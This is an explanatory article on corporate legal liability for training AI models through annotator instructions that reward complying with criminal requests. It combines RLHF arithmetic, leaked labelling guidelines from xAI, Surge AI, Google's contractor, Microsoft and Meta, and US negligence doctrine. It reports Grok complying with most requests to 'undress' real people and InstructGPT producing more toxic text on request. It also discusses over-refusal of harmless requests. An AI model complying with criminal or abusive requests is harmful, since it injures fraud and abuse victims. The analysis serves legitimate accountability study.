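# Corporate liability for training an AI model to comply with criminal requests

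## How instructions to annotators change what a model will do

An AI company may be legally responsible if it trains a model to do whatever users ask, even when the request is criminal. The question arises in criminal law, in civil claims by victims and public authorities, and in company law, which places separate duties on directors. The main disputes concern Grok, xAI's chatbot. The most relevant laws are those of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union and Australia.

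Much of the training at issue relies on annotators (some companies say "tutors", "raters" or "labellers"), whom AI companies pay to write, rank or grade model answers. Annotators follow a labelling instruction, which is a written rule or scoring guide for deciding which answers to prefer. One sentence in that instruction can change which requests the finished model will comply with.

### From the instruction to the ranked pair

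A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the model then tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. The company next fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples or rankings to change how it behaves. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

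Suppose a hypothetical company, Firm F, writes a labelling instruction that tells annotators to prefer the answer that fully does what the user asks and to mark refusals as failures. The instruction has no clause telling annotators to prefer refusal when a request seeks help with a crime. Firm F sends it to a contracting firm, which recruits 500 annotators and trains them to apply it.

Real supply chains are similar, though they vary in length. For an early, well-documented OpenAI project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI now has "thousands and thousands" of contractors improving its models, according to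 *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Annotators have also become further removed from the people who write their instructions. Mercor, a company that sells training data, has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, and one of them told 凤凰网 for its Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that managers called the AI developer only "the client". Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) notes that AI researchers themselves do not always fully understand this pipeline.

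Suppose a user asks Firm F's model for a message that appears to come from a bank, to trick a woman into giving up her password. The model produces two answers. Answer A is the message, and answer B is a refusal with an explanation. An annotator may well think B is better, but she ranks A first because the instruction requires it.

Coyne would call her role "extension": she applies the designers' judgment to a case they have no time to look at. Companies that want this from annotators select people who agree with the designers and check their work against the designers' own answers. Ouyang and colleagues did both. In Anthropic's early RLHF work, which Coyne contrasts with OpenAI's, the researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, whereas Firm F's instruction leaves its annotators almost no discretion.

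The record returned to Firm F contains the request, the answer the annotator chose and the answer the annotator rejected. In this form of training, the model is not given the wording of the instruction, which affects it only through the choices annotators make because of it.

### From ranked pairs to a changed model

Engineers use the ranked pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

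P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same request, with scores, or rewards, r(A) and r(B). P, the probability that an annotator prefers A, depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B), so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts this gap into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

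Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its scores predict the annotators' recorded choices as well as possible. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts and had annotators rank four to nine answers to each, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The trained reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen, so the choices of a few hundred people govern how a model responds in an unlimited number of conversations.

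In the last step the main model answers requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the main model could collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer. They also state the best solution to this trade-off exactly:

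π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request and y is a possible answer. The starting model gives that answer with probability π₀(y | x), and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability π(y | x). The reward of the answer is r(x, y), and exp is the exponential function. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the fine-tuned model differ greatly from the starting model. Z(x) is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

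The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of giving an answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. An answer that the starting model would never give therefore stays at zero probability, whatever its reward, but one that it gives rarely can become common. Fine-tuning of this kind mostly brings out or suppresses what pre-training has already made possible.

Some companies skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the main model directly on the ranked pairs, and its derivation starts from the same two formulas. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two methods as equivalent only under certain conditions, but in both, the annotators' choices shape the model's behaviour.

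### The arithmetic for Firm F

Suppose that Firm F's starting model carries out 5% of criminal requests. Its refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines to carry out, is then 95% for requests of this sort. Suppose also that annotators follow the instruction closely and prefer the compliant answer in 95% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap in reward between compliance and refusal:

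gap = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

To apply the second formula simply, treat every answer as either compliance or refusal, with one reward for each. Dividing the probability of compliance by the probability of refusal removes Z(x), and what remains is a rule about odds:

new odds of compliance = old odds × exp(gap / β)

The old odds of compliance are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. At β = 1 the multiplier is 19, so the new odds are 1 to 1 and the model complies with 50% of criminal requests. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is 19 squared, or 361, so the new odds are 19 to 1 and the model complies with 95%.

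When the instructions include an exception for criminal requests, the same annotators working with the same care prefer refusal in 95% of pairs. The gap becomes −2.94. At β = 1, the new odds of compliance are 1/19 × 1/19, or 1/361, a rate of about 0.3%.

| β | Compliance with criminal requests, no exception | Compliance with criminal requests, with exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
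| 0.5 | 95% | 0.01% |

In each row of the table, a single clause in the labelling instruction accounts for the whole difference. The same instruction has a mild or drastic effect depending on β, an engineering setting that whoever wrote the instruction may never see. If the instruction did not mention refusals and annotators split evenly between the two answers, the gap would be zero and compliance would stay at 5%.

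### What the formulas leave out

Annotators would have to be very obedient to reach the 95% figure. Two people who each follow a rule 95% of the time, and make mistakes independently, will agree on about 90% of pairs. In the project of Ouyang and colleagues, annotators agreed on about 73%, but they were judging overall quality. A flat rule about refusals is easier to apply, so a high figure for Firm F is plausible.

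Noise in annotators' choices can also be biased in one direction. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture and interface design among the things that shift annotators' judgments, and notes that labels drift over time. Working conditions also matter, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, covers unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. Some choices are made by AI instead of people, and Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

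Dividing answers into compliance and refusal is also crude, because an answer can comply in part or comply with a warning. A starting model that complies with 5% of criminal requests on average might almost never help with explosives but often help with petty fraud. The exponential would then act on each kind of request from a different starting compliance rate.

A bigger gap in the simple model is that it doesn't cover requests annotators never saw. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although both made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. A preference for compliance might spread from ordinary requests to criminal ones in a similar way, even if no annotator ever ranked a pair of responses about a crime, or it might not. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model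 can generalise differently from what its trainers intended, and that no training process covers every case. Actual training runs also stop short of the mathematical optimum and mix in other data. The formulas therefore give the direction of the effect reliably but its size only roughly, so someone has to measure the size in a real model.

### System prompts and filters

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, meaning the stored numbers that produce its answers. Two other controls do not change those numbers, and a user usually cannot tell from the chat window which of the three led to a given answer.

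A system prompt is text that the company gives a finished model when it is used, usually hidden from the user. It might tell the model to keep answers short or avoid a topic. The company can rewrite it without retraining the model, and the new text takes effect as soon as the model receives it. How a model responds to a system prompt depends on its training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. The highest are "root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions and cover, among other things, conduct that would violate laws. No system message, outside developer or user may override them. OpenAI trains its models to follow that ranking.

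A filter is a separate program that can block a request before the model receives it or withhold an answer after the model has written it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes "model-level changes", such as training a model to refuse, from "system-level mitigations", such as monitoring for violations of the company's usage policies.

The three controls can have opposing effects. If Firm F put a strict filter in front of its fine-tuned model, users might see few criminal answers even though the model would readily write them. Another company's model might have learned to refuse but still give criminal help because of a badly written system prompt. So a product's answers alone do not show whether its annotators were given a harmful labelling instruction.

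### The InstructGPT rule and later practice

A rule that puts helpfulness first has a real precedent in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed it, told the annotators creating its training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, listing "promoting illegal activity" in their guide as an example of what a harmless answer avoids.

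The researchers acknowledged the mismatch, writing that they "really" cared about truthfulness and harmlessness but that building those priorities into training required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. One difficulty was that the harm in an answer depends on its use, since toxic text might help someone build a detector of toxic text. Another was that a model trained to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. They reported that, as a consequence, InstructGPT followed the user's instruction in most cases, even where that could lead to real-world harm. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than the older GPT-3 at the same size.

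The rule was milder than Firm F's, because it ranked three criteria against one another and did not tell annotators to treat every refusal as a failure. It dates from 2022. A year later, for GPT-4, OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward refusals for certain classes of prompts. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributes some remaining bad behaviour to prompts where the instructions to annotators were "underspecified", and it also describes the model refusing innocuous requests.

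To address this, OpenAI had GPT-4 do part of the grading, using a rubric that staff wrote as a set of multiple-choice rules for classifying answers. The training then rewarded refusing requests known to be harmful and answering requests known to be safe. With this and other measures, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

By 2025 the company had moved away from a plain choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each category of risky request has a written specification of what counts as a safe answer. One score, s, measures how well an answer keeps to the specification, and another, h, measures how helpful it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

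r = h × s

A complete set of instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A polite refusal that points to a lawful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. A high helpfulness score can no longer make up for a serious safety breach, as it could under a rule that put helpfulness first. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the model trained with the new method gave safer answers to requests with both lawful and criminal uses, and about equally safe answers to openly malicious ones.

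Models now do much of the ranking that annotators once did. In one widely used approach, constitutional AI, a model judges answers against principles that people have written. People therefore still write labelling instructions, but for a model. *CompOrca* (2026), a project that sorts existing training data into refusals and compliance, includes the prompt for its AI judge. The prompt begins by describing the judge as a data annotator, and it defines compliance as any attempt to fulfil the request, "even partially, even with caveats or disclaimers". A human annotator might quietly soften a rule she finds wrong or ask about it in the chat room, whereas an AI judge receives the company's wording as direct input to every judgment. The prompt also remains as a record of what the company asked for.

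People still play a large part in the work. Mercor's annotators write model answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents that show people reading real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Models can also still break written rules after training. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

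## What counts as an instruction to comply with criminal requests

Firm F's labelling instruction doesn't mention crime and covers the fake bank message only because it covers everything. Whether such a rule counts as an instruction to help criminals depends on its wording and on what else the company told its annotators.

### Four versions of Firm F's rule

Firm F could have written its rule in four ways, which differ in how openly they deal with crime.

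| Kind of instruction | What Firm F's annotators would read | Preferred answer to the request for a fake bank message |
|---|---|---|
| Express order to assist crime | "When a user asks for help with fraud, prefer the answer that helps most." | The message |
| Always comply, no exception | "Prefer the answer that fully does what the user asks. Mark refusals as failures." | The message |
| Broad permission that removes an earlier limit | "You no longer need to skip requests about fraud. Grade the answers for quality, like any others." | Probably the message, but the wording leaves room for doubt |
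| Comply, with a stated exception | "Prefer the answer that fully does what the user asks. If the request seeks help with a crime, prefer refusal." | The refusal |

An express order to help with fraud and an always-comply rule lead to the same ranked pair, and a model trained on that pair would learn the same thing either way. The two wordings differ as evidence of what the writer had in mind. Someone who writes "help with fraud" has thought about fraud, while someone who writes "fully does what the user asks" might have thought about fraud and chosen not to mention it, or might have had only recipes and tax questions in mind. The always-comply rule is therefore less incriminating, but it can do more damage because it also covers explosives, stalking and any other crime a user might bring up, while the express order covers only fraud.

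A permission makes sense only alongside the rule it replaced. While Firm F's annotators skip requests about fraud, the company receives no ranked pairs on the subject, and training neither rewards nor penalises help with fraud directly. Once they stop skipping, what the model learns depends on the remaining criteria. Suppose that annotators who grade for quality prefer the fake bank message in 70% of pairs, because some of them cannot bring themselves to choose it. If the starting model complies with 5% of such requests and β is 1, then

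new odds of compliance = 1/19 × 70/30 ≈ 0.12

This is a compliance rate of about 11%, against 50% under the always-comply rule.

Removing a limit also takes a decision. A company that deletes a rule on fraud was aware of the subject, which it might have overlooked if it had never had a rule. The deletion may still be innocent, because limits often make models refuse harmless requests and companies loosen them for that reason.

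A stated exception can be narrower than it looks. An exception worded "Do not encourage crime" would not clearly cover the fake bank message, which helps a criminal without encouraging anyone. Firm F's exception covers the message because its wording includes "help".

### Why silence is ambiguous

People often leave exceptions out of instructions. A restaurant manager who tells new waiters to bring customers whatever they order does not mean that they should serve whisky to a ten-year-old. Firm F could argue that its annotators read its rule with the same common sense. That argument would be stronger if the rule stopped at "fully does what the user asks". But Firm F also told annotators to mark refusals as failures, which ruled out the response that common sense recommends for a criminal request. Its quality checks might settle whether annotators had an exception in practice. If the designers'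 own sample rankings favour refusing criminal requests, they did, whatever the text of the rule.

The exception might also be in another document, such as a general safety policy. That works only if annotators have the policy and know that it overrides the labelling instruction, and neither is certain. In a Guardian investigation reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), one of the contractors who rate Google's AI said that raters typically get as little information as possible, or that their guidelines change too quickly to enforce consistently. If Firm F uses an AI judge instead of annotators, the judge will have the policy only if someone puts it in the prompt.

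Meta's detailed rules for its chatbots contradicted its general policy. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages in a story that Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It barred the chatbots from encouraging users to break the law, but it allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and gave sample sentences.

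Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said they were erroneous and that company policy prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. Anyone who followed the document's examples would therefore have been training behaviour that the policy forbade. Because annotators work from the examples they are given, it is hard to assume that a general policy fills the gaps in labelling instructions. Even so, the document did not require such answers. It described its standards as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs, and an annotator can accept one answer while ranking another first.

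A filter could supply the exception even later, when a customer uses the finished product. Annotators would not see the filter, and their instruction would contain no exception whether or not the filter existed.

### The rule that xAI dropped

Journalists have described instructions from xAI, Surge AI, Google's contractor GlobalLogic, OpenAI and Microsoft that loosen limits or don't mention crime. The journalists quote no instruction to comply with every request, including criminal ones, so Firm F's rule remains hypothetical.

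xAI's case concerns a limit that the company removed. In early 2026 Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post that xAI had at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so as not to teach Grok how to make it. Three people described that rule to the Post, and two said that it had changed by summer 2025. One worker on Grok's image generator recalled hearing that it was now fine to label AI-made nude images of people. Another, who worked on audio, said that the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

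xAI had prepared its staff for this. In spring 2025 its human data team, which oversees hundreds of annotators, received a waiver asking members to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". A human resources note later instructed the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. There was a commercial motive too, according to Siddiqui and colleagues: Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was championing a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok.

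The waiver is good evidence that xAI expected annotators to see such material, but weak evidence about which answers they had to prefer, because annotators also have to look at disturbing answers to mark them down.

Dropping the skip rule is best described as a broad permission. Sexual material includes pornography involving consenting adults, which is lawful in many places, and sexual images of children, which are not. The old rule kept annotators away from both, and they encountered both after it was dropped. Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* recounts that Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, 12 of whom had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse material. Some had seen AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

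Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line against all unpleasant content faces a more complex problem with more grey areas. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material, added that a company that allows nudity needs very strong measures to keep out anything involving children. In their view, a company that drops a broad limit on content needs a narrower one in its place.

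It is unclear whether xAI gave its annotators a narrower limit. After Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and that its operating principle was to obey local law. That principle would have been a stated exception if xAI had put it in its labelling instructions, but the Post's account quotes no such instruction. One discouraging sign is that xAI filed no reports with the National Center for 2024, when the centre received 67,000 reports involving generative AI, according to Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed such reports.

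In the Post's reporting, the worker on the image generator, who often saw requests to "undress" someone, estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Nobody had run a fixed set of requests to measure the rate. The estimate is also weak evidence of why Grok complied. The worker began seeing these requests in spring 2025, and the skip rule had changed "by summer", so Grok may already have been complying before the change affected its training. A permissive starting model, a system prompt or a missing filter could each have produced the same rate.

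### Warnings from staff

xAI's own capacity to notice the problem was small. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, two sources told the Post, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Safety staff at X, the social network where many people use Grok, repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might be illegal. Some of them struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. Three senior employees who shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Later that month, xAI's image-editing tools became available to everyone with an X account.

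Other former employees have given similar accounts. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly about safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. A former employee told The Verge that Musk viewed safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Two others told The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content and that this had caused internal pushback, according to Herald Business.

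Most of these people are anonymous, Kim is a party to a lawsuit, and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Still, the sources agree that staff raised concerns before the scandal. Their accounts are much weaker evidence of what the labelling instructions said, because the size of a company's safety team, and whether the company listens to it, don't determine whether annotators are given a sound exception.

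### Loosened rules at Surge AI and Google

Surge AI hires contractors to train models for companies including Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it left an 83-page guide for these workers open to anyone with the link, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025). The introduction says that most of the changes allow chatbots "to do MORE" than before. It also says that workers who mark answers as unsafe when they personally consider them fine may be misreading the rules or "overthinking it".

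The guide limits this broad permission with a criminal-request exception, which bars chatbots from encouraging illegal or violent behaviour that can cause harm. In the guide's examples, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" If the user asks how people break into office buildings, it may explain in general terms that they avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. It may also explain how guns are manufactured, but may not give instructions for making a 3D gun.

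A burglar could get past the first refusal by changing a pronoun, but would then receive only the general explanation. Limiting detail does more to prevent burglary than refusing based on how the question is worded. The word "illegal" is another weakness, and Futurism calls it vague because laws vary between countries. An annotator in Manila grading an answer for a user in Texas would have to guess which law applies.

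Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. The guide was last updated on 16 July 2024, a year before the article. Surge also said that the examples were deliberately provocative so that its models could "learn what dangerous looks like so as to master safety". That explains the alarming prompts but not the introduction's statement to workers that chatbots could now do more.

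Google's contractors also received a looser rule. In April 2025 GlobalLogic sent raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. Under these, essentially, an answer that repeated hate speech, sexually explicit material or violence was not a safety violation as long as the model had not generated the content itself. One rater said the model could now repeat a racial slur the user had typed but could not introduce one. Google replied that its hate speech policies had not changed, and that raters' scores help measure its systems but do not directly affect its models.

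As the reply points out, a bad rule in a grading guide does not train a model to behave badly if the company uses the grades only to measure the finished model, though it does mislead the company about the model. Anyone blaming a leaked guide for a model's conduct would first have to show that the grades were used in training.

### Grading criteria at OpenAI and Microsoft

Someone who read only the definition of an excellent response in OpenAI's instructions for grading ChatGPT's answers could wrongly conclude that the instructions don't address criminal requests. According to Cox, a leaked guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. A well-written response that helps someone commit fraud could meet that definition. But contractors are also instructed to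 escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", which takes doubtful requests out of ordinary grading.

Microsoft's criteria for Copilot, its AI assistant, are barer. Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, describes at least hundreds of contractors who compare images that Copilot has edited at users' request. In a typical task they see the request, the original photograph and two edited versions. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) lists the four things they assess:

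- whether Copilot completed the requested edit
- whether it left the rest of the image alone
- whether the result has visible defects
- whether the image is strong overall

None of the four is a rule for illegal requests. The contractors' job is to judge quality, not to flag or vet content. The instruction to trust their intuition applies only to which edit looks better.

Such a rule was needed because the contractors encountered upskirt photographs and requests to put women into sexual positions. One reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a lewd image of a group of young girls. Another asked for a warning about unsafe content after opening a set of eight upskirt photographs.

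Of the documented cases, Copilot's comes closest to an always-comply rule, because completing the edit counts in an answer's favour whatever the edit is. Unlike Firm F's annotators, who choose between compliance and refusal, Copilot's usually choose between two completed edits. A model can learn from their choices to make better edits, lawful or not, but it doesn't directly learn when to refuse. It would have to learn that elsewhere in Microsoft's process. In its *Transparency Note*, Microsoft says that it worked on safety techniques for the models behind Copilot before releasing Copilot to the public.

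### The exceptions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a detailed exception. One of its root rules bars the model from facilitating or encouraging illicit behaviour, including by giving instructions or improving a plan the user already has. The rule therefore covers help that a ban on encouragement alone would not cover.

The exception depends heavily on what the user reveals. In one example, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume to make sure they buy enough explosives. The model should refuse, even though the calculation is school geometry. If another user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, the model should answer. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and comply. It should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to comply.

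Whatever the user's purpose, a separate root rule bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities. The model may describe methamphetamine in general terms but may not give a recipe with quantities and temperatures. A criminal who hides his purpose might therefore obtain a volume but not a recipe. The design permits some unknowing help because a model that treated every ambiguous question as criminal would refuse many innocent people, and an exception can be serious even if it doesn't catch every crime.

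Even the Model Spec has deliberate gaps. OpenAI notes that its usage policies prohibit spamming and scamming, but that the Model Spec does not specifically address some of these uses, which the company handles mainly through controls outside the model. It does so because the harm depends on what people do with a text after the model has written it. The same polite request for payment can be honest or part of a fraud.

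The Model Spec cannot prove what a particular annotator read. OpenAI says that the public version may omit details but is fully consistent with its intended model behaviour. Testing that claim for a given model would require comparing the public version with the labelling instructions used for that model.

### Lawful reasons to leave the exception out

An unqualified rule may be right for a model that the public will never use. AI companies train helpful-only models, which don't refuse requests, to find out what their systems can do. Suppose Firm F's ordinary model refuses 95 of 100 requests to write malicious software and succeeds at four of the other five. Its testers have learned little about how dangerous the model could be if someone got around its refusals. A helpful-only version attempts all 100, and if it succeeds at 80, Firm F knows how strong its protections need to be.

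An exception for crime would spoil this kind of experiment. This justifies omitting the exception only while the model stays inside the company and its training data stay separate. If an engineer later uses the same ranked pairs to train the public product, the test instruction, even with its wording unchanged, becomes an instruction for that product.

Companies also ask people to write harmful answers so that they can teach a model to refuse. An annotator might be told to "write a convincing fake bank message", which out of context looks like an express order to assist fraud. If Firm F then records that message as the rejected answer and a refusal as the chosen one, the training pushes the model away from fraud. Harmful examples can also train a filter to recognise criminal requests. Whether such an order helps teach a model to comply therefore depends on how the firm labels the answer,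 which the annotator may never learn.

A third reason is that one group of graders may be scoring only helpfulness, with safety scored separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 method multiplies the two scores, so a safety score of zero cancels the reward, and whoever scores helpfulness could properly ignore crime. A leaked copy of the helpfulness guide would look just like Firm F's rule. Copilot's four criteria might also be only one part of such a system.

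Finally, a company may rely on safeguards outside the model, such as filters, account bans and human review. OpenAI says that changing model behaviour cannot deal with every risk. But a safeguard supplies the missing exception only if it works against the crime in question. X usually caught child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images. A picture Grok had just edited was new, so it would not automatically trigger a match. A filter also protects the public only where the company controls the product. If Firm F released the model for anyone to download, users could run it without the filter, and the main protection left would be what the annotators had taught the model.

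## Negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose

How much blame Firm F deserves for its always-comply rule depends largely on what its people knew and wanted when they wrote and kept using it. The law ranks these states of mind by blameworthiness, and different legal claims require different ones. A victim can often win compensation by proving carelessness. To win punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant, the victim must prove a more blameworthy state of mind, and many crimes require knowledge or purpose.

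### Six degrees of fault

The most influential American definitions of negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose are in section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. The usual American test for wilful blindness comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Definitions of gross negligence vary between states, and the one below is California's, which the state's Supreme Court restated in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007).

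| Degree of fault | What someone has to prove about the defendant |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not they noticed the risk |
| Gross negligence | Failed to take even scant care, or departed in an extreme way from what a reasonable person would do |
| Recklessness | Was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and consciously disregarded it |
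| Wilful blindness | Believed it highly probable that a fact was true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it |
| Knowledge | Was aware that a fact was true, or practically certain that a result would follow |
| Purpose | Had the conduct or the result as their conscious object |

The first row gives the civil version of negligence. The Model Penal Code sets a higher bar for crimes, requiring that the failure to notice the risk be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Recklessness also requires a gross deviation, but the reckless person noticed the risk. Someone can therefore be grossly negligent without being reckless if they missed a danger that almost anyone else would have seen.

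*Global-Tech* shows how much wilful blindness requires. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. He missed the rival's patent, and Pentalpha went on selling the fryer. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge, because Pentalpha had withheld the fact most likely to lead the lawyer to the patent. The Court also rejected a looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", under which a company could "know" a fact without having done anything to avoid learning it. The Model Penal Code doesn't require deliberate avoidance. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false.

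The Code also applies its tests separately to each part of an offence. A driver may speed on purpose but be only reckless about hitting someone. Similarly, a company can delete a safety rule on purpose but be only reckless or negligent about the injuries that follow.

Other countries use similar categories but define them slightly differently. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* (2003), a person in England is reckless if they unreasonably take a risk they are aware of, even if the risk is not substantial. Australia's federal Criminal Code requires a substantial risk. The French Penal Code requires intention by default, and punishes deliberate endangerment or carelessness only where a statute provides for it. In all of these systems, a company that noticed the danger is in a worse legal position than one that didn't.

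### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless to leave a barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. In that case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, he expressed negligence as an inequality. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

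Suppose that adding a criminal-request exception would cost Firm F $300,000, which covers rewriting the labelling instruction, retraining annotators and ranking some of the old pairs again. Suppose also that the exception would avoid 20 expected injuries of $250,000 each. With many possible injuries, P × L becomes the expected number of injuries times the average loss:

P × L = 20 × $250,000 = $5,000,000

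The harm avoided is nearly 17 times the cost, so Firm F was negligent to leave the exception out. Preventing just two injuries would have justified the cost.

The 20 injuries are only those that the exception would prevent, so they exclude any fraud in which the fraudster would have written an equally convincing bank message himself. If a filter already stopped 19 of the 20, the exception would prevent only one injury, worth $250,000, and omitting the exception would be reasonable. B should also include honest users' losses when the model starts refusing harmless requests, but those losses would have to exceed $4.7 million to change the result for Firm F.

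None of these quantities measures what anyone at Firm F believed, so failing the test shows only negligence. A lawyer could argue that a ratio of 17 to 1 is an extreme departure from reasonable care, and so gross negligence, but the formula has no threshold at which ordinary negligence becomes gross. To prove recklessness, the lawyer would need evidence that somebody was aware of the risk.

A bad answer does not always prove negligence. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* describes a court's finding that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because it had worked to reduce errors and repeatedly warned users about them. The judge wrote that holding the company liable simply for running a system that can make mistakes would be "strict liability, not negligence". By the same reasoning, a victim of Firm F's model has to point to a precaution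 the company should have taken, such as including the missing exception.

### Conscious disregard and punitive damages

If Firm F's managers had worked out the same figures before launch and still left the exception out, those figures would also be evidence that they knew about the risk. In a similar case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and that a fix would be cheap, but put it off to save money.

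Section 3294 of California's Civil Code now allows punitive damages where a defendant is guilty of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice can mean either an intention to injure the claimant or "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court explained that conscious disregard requires that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them.

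This is close to recklessness but harder to prove. The conduct must be despicable as well as risky, and the claimant must prove malice by "clear and convincing evidence". For ordinary compensation, the claimant need only show that negligence is more likely than not. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must also trace the malice to someone senior enough.

### Changing one fact at a time

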